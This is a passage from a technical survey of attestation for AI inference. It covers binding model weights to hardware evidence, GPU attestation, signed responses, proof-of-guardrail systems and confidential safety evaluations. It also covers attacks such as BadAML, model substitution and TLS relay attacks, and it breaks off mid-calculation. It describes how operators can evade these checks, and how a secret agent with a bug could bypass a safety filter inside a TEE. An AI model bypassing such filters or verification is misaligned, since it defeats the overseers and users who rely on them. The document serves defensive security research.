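*Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the attack applies to most products based on confidential virtual machines. Meyer reproduced it against Contrast, whose execution policies refuse unlisted containers. Those policies can't stop the attack, because the malicious program runs in the kernel before the agent that enforces them starts. Researchers first published the attack in 2024, according to Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, and Meyer described Contrast's defence in July 2026.

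There are two main defences. Meta includes the hash of the expected table in the launch measurement, and its bootloader compares the host's table with that hash. Attestation then covers the tables, but the hypervisor generates them from the guest's memory size, processor count and devices, so a new hardware configuration may need a new approved hash. Takekoshi and colleagues instead confine AML programs to safe regions of memory with a sandbox, which they tested on 18 types of cloud machine. Contrast uses a similar sandbox, which limits AML to memory the guest already shares with the host. With a sandbox, the verifier doesn't need to know the tables' contents in advance.

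Either defence changes the guest's software and therefore its measurement. Machines without the fix still produce valid evidence that matches their old reference values, so users are protected only once their verifiers stop accepting those values.

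## Can attestation show which AI model produced an answer?

If a server has a fix for BadAML, runs software that anyone can rebuild from public source code, and passes every check, the user knows which program received the prompt but not which model answered it. The processor finishes the launch measurement before the program reads the weights from disk, so the processor never hashes the weights itself. To identify the model, the user has to connect the attestation evidence to the weights on the disk, the weights to the GPU that computes with them, and the GPU's output to the text on the screen.

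### From the evidence to the weights

Tinfoil makes the first connection with dm-verity, the part of the Linux kernel that checks each disk block as a program reads it. Tinfoil (2026) prepares the weights with a tool called Modelwrap, which downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, where many developers publish open weights, and checks the files against the site's checksums. Modelwrap then packs the files into a read-only disk image with a fixed layout and builds a tree of hashes over the image.

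Take 140 GB of weights, which is about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. In blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), that makes 34 million blocks. Each block has a 32-byte hash, and 128 of these hashes fill a new 4 KiB block, which gets a hash of its own. Each level of the tree is therefore 128 times smaller than the one below it:

| Level | Number of 4 KiB blocks |
|---|---|
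| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes of the weights | 267,029 |
| Second level of hashes | 2,087 |
| Third level of hashes | 17 |
| Top block | 1 |

The hash of the top block is the root hash. The hash blocks take up 1.1 GB in total, or 0.8% of the size of the weights, and Tinfoil measured the same percentage on real models. The 32-byte root hash goes into the configuration file, which the launch measurement already covers, so the measurement also fixes the contents of all 140 GB of weights.

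The kernel checks each block of weights against all four levels of hashes as the AI server reads it. To get a changed block past this check, the operator would have to update the stored hashes up to and including the root hash, which would change the launch measurement.

These checks make loading take about 80% longer when every block comes from a fast disk. The checks end once the weights are in GPU memory, so the model answers at full speed. Preparing Kimi K2, a 554 GB open-weight model, took 13 minutes, and Tinfoil has to do this only once per version.

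With an open-weight model, anyone can run Modelwrap on the same version and check whether they get the same root hash. With a secret model, users can tell only whether the weights have changed. They have to take the developer's word for which model the hash belongs to.

Even with an open-weight model, the root hash identifies only the files on the disk. Server software can still convert the weights to fewer bits while loading them, or cut off long conversations to save memory. Tinfoil's launch measurement also covers the settings that control this, but someone who compared only the root hash would miss them.

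Hashes also identify models more precisely than names do. Phala, a company that serves open-weight models from TEEs, offers an "uncensored" version of Gemma 4. According to its listing, this version had 11 refusals out of 100, compared with 100 out of 100 for Google's original. An app that showed only "Gemma 4" would hide this difference, but the two models have different root hashes.

### From the processor to the GPU

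The weights and the prompt leave the processor's protected memory when they go to the GPU, so the GPU needs its own protection and attestation. Each of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs contains a private identity key, and Nvidia certifies the matching public key. Schambach and colleagues describe attestation on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. When the GPU boots, it creates an attestation key pair and signs the public key with its identity key. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report. The software then checks the certificates, asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the measurements in the report with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware.

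The processor and the GPU also agree on a shared key and use it to encrypt everything that passes between them. The host still carries this data but can't read it, or change it without being detected.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, not the model. A user can infer which weights are in GPU memory only because measured software on the processor read them through dm-verity and sent them over the encrypted link. An attacker who can forge the processor's evidence can therefore pass off a different model as the expected one, even if the GPU's report is genuine.

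Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 encrypt their NVLink traffic, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running models on eight of them inside one TDX guest. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in confidential mode on eight of the older H200s. The statement in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) that confidential GPUs had no multi-GPU support is out of date.

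#### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran each workload on the same server and disks with the protection on and off.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Speed lost with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts, one GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Answering prompts, four GPUs, patched software | About 1.5% |
| Answering prompts, eight GPUs, patched software | About 3% |
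| Answering prompts, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU itself computes as fast as before. Most of the cost on a single GPU comes from communicating with it. The processor sends the GPU a command for each operation, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command:

added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 µs

In one test, the server program vLLM needed about 185 commands to generate the next token for each of eight users, so the formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time. The measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. A feature called CUDA Graphs avoids most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them with a single command. In a synthetic test without CUDA Graphs, the protected GPU took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one, and using the feature reduced this to 1.04 times.

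The large loss with standard software had a related cause. The program had to wait for each token to travel back to the processor before starting the next step, and a patch removed the wait.

With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic adds overhead that software can't remove. The overhead is greatest while the GPUs process the prompt, so it takes up a smaller share of the total time when answers are long. On eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from about 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

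Other measurements vary widely. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports 98% of normal performance. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% on an H100 serving 64 requests at once, but 15% with a single request. Schambach and colleagues found overheads of 35% to 63% on an H200 with older software. Much of this variation probably comes from the software and the number of simultaneous requests, since Asad and Grunseid measured both extremes on the same chip.

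Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and did not test it. They also did not measure models spread over several servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between GPU memory and the network card, so data must go through the CPU. Very large deployments may therefore lose more speed.

### From the server to the text

A user who has checked everything so far knows that the server loaded a certain model, but not that a given answer came from that model. An operator could run an attested server alongside an ordinary one with a cheaper model, show users the evidence from the first and send them answers from the second.

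Encrypting the prompt to the attested key prevents the simplest version of this, because the second server cannot read the prompt or reply over the same protected connection. But this convinces only the user whose app made the connection. If the user forwards the answer to a colleague, the colleague again has only text and a label.

A signed response solves this problem. The measured program creates a signing key inside the TEE and ties it to the evidence in the same way as the encryption key. It then signs a message with every answer, for example

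H(model) || H(prompt) || H(answer)

Anyone who later receives the prompt, answer, signature and evidence can check that they belong together and whether a reseller or an app changed the text on the way. Phala advertises signed responses of this kind. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE instead produces new hardware evidence for every answer, and that evidence also includes the model's score on a safety test.

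Without a signature, there is no reliable way to settle a dispute about which model produced a single answer. Running the model again doesn't help, even with randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models, always choosing the most likely next token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the copies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

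Bicakci proposes that funding agencies keep a signed record when they score a grant application with an AI model. The record would contain hashes of the original file and of the cleaned-up text the model received, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the output. If an applicant appealed, an auditor could use the record to confirm that the agency had applied the declared model and rules to the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

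A signature covers only what the program includes in the signed message. If the program leaves out the system prompt, and the measured configuration doesn't fix the prompt either, the operator can give the model hidden instructions and the signatures will still be valid. The program can also sign text it received from elsewhere, as a router does.

### An attested router with an ordinary provider behind it

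Suppose a company runs a router in a TEE. The router takes the user's prompt, sends it to another company's API, and returns the answer with a signature. The router's code is public, and its evidence passes every check. The user can conclude that the router sent the prompt to the named API and returned the reply unchanged. But the API provider's server produced no evidence, so checking the router can't show which weights that server used or whether it kept the prompt.

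In Tinfoil's *Simple Attestation Architecture*, the model's server presents evidence too, and the router checks it before forwarding a prompt. A router that skips this check can present equally valid evidence of its own, so only someone who knows the router's code can tell whether it performs the check.

### Proof that a safety filter ran

The same gap affects a system meant to prove that an AI agent uses a safety filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who runs a chatbot, claims to filter its answers, and wants to keep its design secret. The developer puts a public program containing the filter into a TEE, which measures the program. The program then loads the private chatbot and passes its messages through the filter. For each answer, the TEE signs the program's measurement and a hash of the user's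 message and the reply.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed the filter's code ten times, and altered the evidence and the reply 100 times each. The verifier detected every change. Responses and filter checks took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and generating the evidence added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would have been enough without a TEE, mainly because everything in a Nitro Enclave has to fit in memory.

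Jin and colleagues also explain that a valid proof does not guarantee a safe answer, because the filter makes mistakes. In their test, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. The developer can also evade the filter deliberately. Its code is public, so he can practise on his own copy until he finds harmful text that gets through. Their example is a financial news bot that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice.

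The secret agent could also bypass the filter. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, and if a bug lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, it could send unfiltered replies. Jin and colleagues suggest that the program accept only text prompts from the developer, not executable code. They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

Their test setup also has the router's weakness. The agent's answers came from GPT-5.1 through an outside API, and Llama Guard 3 also ran outside the TEE, through OpenRouter. The evidence therefore shows that the program requested Llama Guard's verdict, but not that Llama Guard produced it. OpenRouter is the marketplace where Parikh found an endpoint that was apparently serving the wrong model. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust outside APIs. Running a filter this small inside the TEE would be better.

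### Testing weights without seeing them

Attestation can also link a model to its safety test results. A TEE can hold both the model's weights, which AI companies rarely give to outside auditors, and the test questions, which auditors want to keep secret so that companies can't train on them.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and the company first verify the TEE. The company then sends it encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it encrypted questions and test code. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes signed evidence that links the hashes of the weights, questions and code to the score. When the company later offers the model to the public, another TEE loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the published evidence. A user can then check that an answer came from the model that got the score.

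The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on CPUs, because Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on a similar CPU without a TEE, and $0.12 on the GPU. The later results on confidential GPUs suggest that most of this cost is now avoidable.

To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues quantized it to four bits per weight. Their design can attest that a small model is a quantized copy of a larger one, and they argue that testing the copy is therefore a valid approximation of testing the original. Whether it is valid depends on the test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the quantized model scored 51.4% in the TEE and the unquantized one scored 58.9% on the GPU. Someone still has to judge whether a score for one model applies to the other, because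 the attestation only shows how the two are related.

#### Google's double-blind test

In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first test of this kind with a company's secret model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud. One set of secret questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, and another from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's institute used only the old, public model GPT-2 and part of a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, the software that managed both tests.

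Each side verifies the TEE before uploading anything, and the code runs only after both have approved it. Approving code is difficult when some of it is secret. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code, and the TEE ensures that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A company can therefore hide how its model works while showing that the model's code can't leak the questions.

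Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. This is too optimistic, since Intel and AMD don't promise that their chips will withstand someone who taps the memory connection. In this pilot, the evaluators were hiding their questions from Google on machines that Google owned. Using a third party's data centre would have been a stronger test.

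Users of Gemini also can't tell whether the result applies to the model that answers them. The evaluators tested the weights Google uploaded to the TEE, but the public service would need separate evidence to show that it runs the same weights. Schnabl and colleagues' design includes such evidence.

#### Looking inside the model

Some safety tests need more than a model's answers. An auditor may want to read the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while processing text) or change them to see how the model's behaviour shifts. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system that allows this inside a TEE and restricts what data the auditor can take out. The restriction matters because detailed internal data could reveal the company's secrets.

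McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for Tinfoil, report that Pour Demain tried the approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200s on Tinfoil's platform. The test used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out activations as each layer of the model runs. Confidential mode made the test 33% to 38% slower, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary use.

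The slowdown came mainly from turning off CUDA Graphs, a feature that replays recorded commands, rather than from copying activations. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so it turns the feature off, and the processor again has to send every command separately over the encrypted link. In one comparison, confidential mode made the server 33.1% slower with CUDA Graphs off and no tool attached, and 38.3% slower with the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers an auditor wants to examine.

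*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system. The paper describes the confidential computing hardware as ready for production, but the interface that would give auditors useful signals without exposing the weights still has to be built and tested.

### When the GPU is outside the TEE

Most GPUs can't join a TEE, including Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from the generation before the H100. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) expect older GPUs to stay in use for years because they are expensive to replace. Users need another way to check which model produced an answer on these GPUs.

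#### Testing from outside

Black-box tests need no cooperation from the host, but a dishonest host can defeat them in several ways. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares a service's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model. The test usually failed to detect quantized versions of smaller models, even when they produced every answer. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the host used the quantized version for 20% of requests.

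Standard benchmarks were not much more helpful. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A host can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A host that doesn't disclose its temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, can blame a low score on the temperature.

The most sensitive test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. But these vary slightly between machines, and the tester needs a copy of the weights, which rules out closed models. Many hosts also don't provide the probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned none.

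Researchers are still improving these tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test, tried on 16 models, that also estimates what share of requests a host sends to a substitute model.

#### Checking a sample of the work

A TEE on the processor can check an untrusted GPU by repeating a random sample of its calculations. Ge and colleagues did this for training with differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that no single person's data has much influence on the model. The noise makes the model worse, so a company might leave it out. In their system, the GPU does the heavy calculations, while the TEE adds the noise, updates the model and checks the sample. This made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower on language tasks. Doing everything inside the TEE took eight to nine times as long.

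If the TEE checks each step with probability q, the chance of catching an operator who cheats on m steps is

1 − (1 − q)^m

With 1% of steps checked, an operator who cheats on 500 steps is caught 99.3% of the time, but one who cheats on a single step is caught only 1% of the time. That may be acceptable in training, because Ge and colleagues found that the attacks they tried gained little from fewer than 50 dishonest steps. If someone adapted the method to spot-check the tokens of an answer, an operator could usually change a one-word reply without being caught. Each check would also require running the whole model on the processor.

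Processors and GPUs round numbers differently, so the TEE has to accept small discrepancies. Ge and colleagues point out that an operator can hide small manipulations within this tolerance, so their system keeps a running total of the discrepancies it finds. The discrepancies caused by a lightly quantized copy of an AI model might be hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

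A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that needs no trusted chip. It can show that a particular answer came from certain weights without revealing them, but it requires a great deal of computation. According to Ge and colleagues, proofs of private training can take more than 1,000 times as long as the training itself, even for a model with 10 million parameters. Bicakci calls the method prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters and sees it as an option for the medium to long term.

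| Method | Works with an ordinary GPU? | Can it verify a single answer? | Does it hide the prompt from the operator? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested processor and GPU with signed responses | No | Yes | Yes, against software attacks | About 1–3% of speed if well configured |
| Black-box tests | Yes | No | No | Often hundreds of prompts per test |
| Recomputing a sample in a TEE | Yes | Only with some probability | No | 4–15% in training, untested for answers |
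| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Yes | No, if the operator runs the model | Over 1,000 times for training a tiny model |

### Who offers attested inference now

Tinfoil and Phala sell access to open-weight models in TEEs with GPUs. Cohere develops its own models, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service, Model Vault Encrypted, that runs them in confidential virtual machines with confidential GPUs. Intel's attestation service checks the evidence. According to Bicakci, Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service has a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. Meta uses attestation for AI features in WhatsApp, and Apple uses it for Private Cloud Compute.

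The companies with the strongest models have done less for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles and risks for such a system, but it does not offer a product. Google's test with Gemini gave evidence only to the evaluators. People who use the usual Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini apps still seem to have no way to check which weights produced an answer.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor or control AI models in use and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. But that rating assumes the company running the model cooperates. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and may lie about which model it is.

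## Does the evidence come from the machine that answers, and where is it?

All the checks so far assume that the evidence describes the machine at the other end of the connection. A dishonest operator can violate this assumption with a relay attack. When the user's app sends a challenge, the operator's machine forwards it to a server running the expected code and returns that server's evidence as its own. The signature, the measurements and the nonce are all correct, but the app sends the prompt to the operator's machine.

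In a related attack, called diversion, someone redirects a connection from the intended server to a compromised machine that runs the same approved software. In February 2025 the security researcher Sardar reported that a proposed protocol failed to authenticate the server even if attestation worked perfectly, so the user could learn which software was running but not whose machine it was running on.

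### A relay attack, message by message

Most apps connect to servers over TLS, the protocol that also secures websites. A TLS 1.3 connection starts with a handshake:

1. The app sends a random number and the public half of a temporary key.
2. The server replies with the public half of its own temporary key. Each side combines its private half with the other's public half, and both arrive at the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper can't calculate.
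3. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key. It then sends a "Finished" message, which contains a checksum of the handshake.
4. Both sides derive the application keys from the shared secret and the messages up to this point. These keys encrypt the prompt and the answer.

In attested TLS, the server also sends evidence. Several designs put the evidence into the third step, inside the certificate, which is known as intra-handshake or early attestation. Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on confidential data, worked this way up to version 0.8.2. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the details. The client sends a 64-byte nonce, and the server creates a fresh key pair for every connection. The evidence contains

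SHA3-512(public key || nonce)

so it covers both the server's key and the client's challenge. An attacker who controls the network between them could still proceed as follows:

1. The app sends its first message, with the nonce, and the attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the honest server and sends the same nonce.
3. The honest server creates a key pair, obtains evidence for the public key and the nonce, and returns its certificate.
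4. The attacker gets hold of the certificate's private key.
5. The attacker answers the app with his own temporary key and the honest server's certificate, and signs the handshake with the stolen private key.
6. The app finds the right nonce, key and measurements, and sends the prompt. It encrypts the prompt with keys that it shares with the attacker.

The fourth step is the hardest, because the private key should never leave the TEE. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access to the server and side-channel attacks among the ways to extract it. Cocos AI uses fresh keys, so the attacker would have to extract one while the app was waiting for a reply. A server is an easier target if it keeps one key for months, since a single theft would be enough, or if it receives its key from outside.

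An attacker may be able to guess the key instead of stealing it. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Software that relied on those numbers might generate predictable keys. The evidence would not reveal this, because it contains a hash of the public key but no record of how the server generated the key.

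If the evidence covers only a nonce and no key, the attacker can skip the fourth step and use their own key. An operator with one genuine TEE server could do this to make any number of ordinary servers look attested.

### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

The report data can hold other values besides a nonce and a public key. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven candidates with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They tested this condition:

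if a client accepts evidence e on a connection with secret x, and a server issued e on a connection with secret y, then x = y

A relay attack involves two connections with different secrets, so the condition fails. Sardar and colleagues tested the condition for three secrets. Level 1 is the shared secret from the second step of the handshake, level 2 is the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message, and level 3 is the application key, which protects the prompt. A design that reaches one level also reaches those below it.

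The November 2026 version of their findings gives these results:

| Value in the evidence | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing, in an earlier design | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | No known system | None |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No known system | 1 |
| Server's public key | No known system | None |
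| Nonce and early exporter | No known system | 1 |
| Nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to 0.8.2, the Confidential Computing Consortium's test code, Meta's updated design | None |
| Nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft | 1 |
| Proposed repair, which changes the server's signature message | No known system | 2 |

The results for the early exporter have changed. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), a message sent to the IETF's TLS mailing list in March, reports that all seven candidates failed even level 1. Whichever result holds, none of them protects the key that matters to the user.

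Even the proposed repair doesn't reach level 3, because the server has to send its evidence before the Finished message, and the application key depends on that message. The evidence therefore can't include anything derived from the application key. Level 2 is too weak because its key exists before the server has authenticated itself.

"None" in the table covers two cases with very different risks. A nonce alone gives no protection against relaying, but adding a public key gives good protection as long as the private key stays secret. The analysis assumes that the private key has leaked. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but maintain that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE. They still argue for changing it because a protocol shouldn't depend on a single assumption, particularly one that researchers have broken on real hardware.

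The Trail of Bits audit of Meta's earlier design missed this flaw. According to Sardar, one of the auditors explained that they hadn't used formal methods. Reviewers who read code can easily miss an attack in which every program does what its author intended.

CVE-2026-33697, the public database entry for the flaw in Cocos AI, appeared in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. No patch was available at the time. Version 0.9.0 of Cocos AI later moved attestation to after the handshake.

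The November draft by Sardar and colleagues counts 20 such entries against early attestation systems, some rated above 9. This total overstates the relay problem because it also includes flaws in access control, key storage and message parsing. The highest-rated entry, at 9.6, concerns Contrast's execution policies. The draft also compares these scores with those of attacks on the hardware, several of which have no score. A missing score doesn't mean an attack is harmless, because chip makers don't usually treat physical attacks as vulnerabilities in their products.

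### Is the hardware still sound?

Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in one family of protocols, and objects to news reports of the research that suggested confidential computing itself was broken. In a relay attack, the evidence is genuine and the processor has measured the right software. The analysis of the attack also assumes that the hardware's root of trust is sound. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the argument is right about nonce-only designs, where the attack works even if the hardware has no flaws.

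It is less convincing for designs that include the server's key, because the attacker first needs the private key, which he could get by, for example, breaking the TEE's isolation. The protocol then makes the damage worse, because an attacker who extracts a key from a machine in his own basement can use it to impersonate a server in a guarded data centre, provided both run the same software and the app doesn't check which machine signed the evidence.

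Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, propose protecting the key with an SVSM, a small module that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with more privileges than the guest's kernel. A bug in the AI server would then be less likely to expose the key, but an attacker who breaks the processor's isolation could presumably still reach it.

Van Lare's own remedy is to attest first and connect afterwards. A key service checks each TEE and gives a secret only to those that pass, and the machines use that secret to set up their connections. This suits a company that connects its own servers, but it is awkward for a public chatbot because each user would need to share a secret with the server.

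The secret also has to reach the TEE. If the key service encrypts it to a key named in the evidence, an attacker with the matching private key can read it, so the scheme still depends on the original assumption, only at an earlier stage. A machine in a basement can run the approved software, pass attestation and receive the secret, so Van Lare goes too far in concluding that diversion to another location "stops being possible".

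### Attesting after the handshake

To repair this, Sardar and colleagues favour finishing the handshake first. The app then sends a nonce over the encrypted connection, and the server returns evidence that covers the nonce and a value derived from the connection's secrets. Both ends can calculate this value, which differs for every connection.

If the attacker tries to relay again, he has one connection to the app and another to the honest server. The honest server includes the value for its connection with the attacker in its evidence. The app compares this with the value for its own connection, finds a mismatch and withholds the prompt. A stolen certificate key no longer helps, because the attacker can't make the approved program attest to a connection it doesn't have.

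This adds one round trip, and because the connection is already open, the app has to hold back the prompt until the check is complete. But the app can ask for new evidence later without reconnecting, which is useful for AI servers that run for weeks. In early attestation, by contrast, anyone who connects can read details of the server's hardware and firmware before the server has identified them.

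The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group is meant to settle on a standard. Its charter requires a link between the evidence and the connection but rules out changes to TLS itself. That probably excludes the level 2 repair, which modifies a TLS message. One motive for the analysis, according to Sardar (2026), was the responsible IETF director's instruction to exhaustively explore attestation during the handshake.

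Two approaches remain. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) proposes extensions that carry evidence during the handshake, and newer versions can also repeat the attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the attestation during the handshake still contains no shared secret, so an attacker can relay it, and that the later attestation would be enough by itself. The rival draft, EXPAT, uses attestation only after the handshake. Sardar co-wrote it, so he has a stake in the outcome.

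Others, however, have acted on the findings. A peer-reviewed conference accepted the analysis, and some participants in the working group reproduced the results with their own models. An earlier IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its test code the same month, and the company Privasys changed its software in September. At the end of November, both remaining approaches were still proposals by individuals, and the IETF had no standard for attested TLS.

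The November draft lists Contrast and Meta's Private Processing as still vulnerable. Both now use a nonce with a public key, so an attacker would need a leaked private key. Since version 1.16.0, Contrast has also offered an optional check that accepts only machines with approved hardware identifiers. This stops an attacker from using a key stolen from any other machine, but someone has to decide which identifiers to approve.

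### A genuine machine in an unknown place

Even if the evidence comes from the machine that answers, it doesn't show whether that machine is in a data centre or a garage. The evidence and its certificates include identifiers for the hardware, such as the chip ID in AMD's reports. A verifier can use these to recognize a machine it has seen before, but they don't reveal who has the machine now.

Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, record a question from the SEAT group about how the relying party finds out which identifiers are legitimate. The relying party can find out from a custody endorsement, which links an identifier to whoever holds the machine.

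People who want such endorsements have struggled to get them. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual engineer recalls that a working group with people from Google and elsewhere formed after his talk in November 2024. The group pressed for improvements to Intel's attestation system for data centres, but the effort faded when several members moved on.

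#### Statements from owners and inspectors

The simplest endorser is the server's owner. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the company that owns a server signs a statement that the platform with a given identifier belongs to it. A user who trusts a large cloud company's buildings could then reject evidence from any machine the company hasn't claimed. The user has to trust the owner to keep the list accurate, to remove servers it sells or scraps, and to protect the signing key. The endorsement doesn't protect the user from the owner. It also doesn't prove location, since a company can own a server in someone else's building.

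Contrast already ships a more limited version, a list of approved identifiers. Sardar and colleagues complain that its users have to "blindly trust" Edgeless Systems for these, which makes the company part of the trusted computing base. Someone has to write any such list, though, so what matters is whether the user has a better reason to trust its author than the operator.

Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that build on TEEs, keeps a public registry of hardware identifiers that its members have linked to data centres. The registry has several levels of assurance, because a single inspection is weaker evidence than repeated checks. A user who relies on it trusts the inspectors to be competent and honest, even though some of them sell services that run on such machines. The user also trusts that nobody has moved the server since the last check, although its owner could do so in an afternoon.

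#### Statements from the cloud provider

A cloud company can also vouch for a machine automatically. Many cloud virtual machines come with a virtual TPM, and the provider certifies its signing key. Google's certificates, for example, include the zone where the virtual machine runs. The verifier then receives two quotes, one under Intel's root for the TEE and one from the TPM under the provider's root for the location.

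The verifier must make sure that both describe the same machine, or the relay problem returns. An operator could run the TEE in his garage, rent an ordinary virtual machine from Google and forward the garage machine's TPM requests to it. Putting the TPM's key into the report data doesn't prevent this, because the guest in the garage would include the key of whichever TPM it could reach.

Comparing the boot records helps because the virtual TPM has recorded what the rented machine started, and the TDX registers have recorded what the garage machine started. To make the records match, the operator would have to start the approved software on the rented machine too, and that software wouldn't forward TPM requests for him. The user trusts the provider to issue certificates honestly and run its virtual TPMs properly, but doesn't have to let the provider read the prompt.

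#### One signature for everything

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves don't require combining two statements, because Amazon designs the Nitro hardware, runs it in its own cloud and signs the evidence. A valid signature therefore means the enclave is running on Amazon's machines. Nobody can buy the same server and set it up at home. Nitro Enclaves have been in commercial use for years.

The drawback of Nitro is that the user must rely on Amazon alone, and Amazon could in principle sign evidence for an enclave that doesn't exist. With TDX in Google's cloud, Intel vouches for the processor and Google for the location, so neither company can easily fake the whole arrangement by itself.

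| Method | Who vouches for custody | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The machine's owner | The owner's records and signing key |
| Contrast's approved identifiers | Edgeless Systems, or whoever supplies the list | The author of the list |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of companies | Its inspections, and that the machine hasn't moved |
| Certified virtual TPM | The cloud provider | The provider's certificates and virtual TPM software |
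| Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | Amazon, for the isolation as well as the location |

All of these methods replace a technical question with the question of whether an institution can be trusted. That may be a good exchange, because a large cloud company has a reputation to lose and would need many employees to stay silent about an attack, while the owner of a single server in a garage can attack it without anyone noticing.

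### The other workloads on the same hardware

Evidence can identify a guest's software and, with an endorsement, who holds the machine, but it doesn't show what else the operator is running. A TDX quote describes one virtual machine, and the hypervisor can start others next to it, protected or not, without changing the quote. Evidence from a GPU likewise covers only that GPU, even if the one in the next slot is training a different model.

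A user who wants one private answer can mostly ignore this. It matters to a regulator who wants to know that a data centre only answers prompts, or that a company has declared all its large training runs. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is roughly the peak speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision. The operator provides flawless evidence for 99% of them and diverts the other 1%:

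10,000 × 1% × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 116 days

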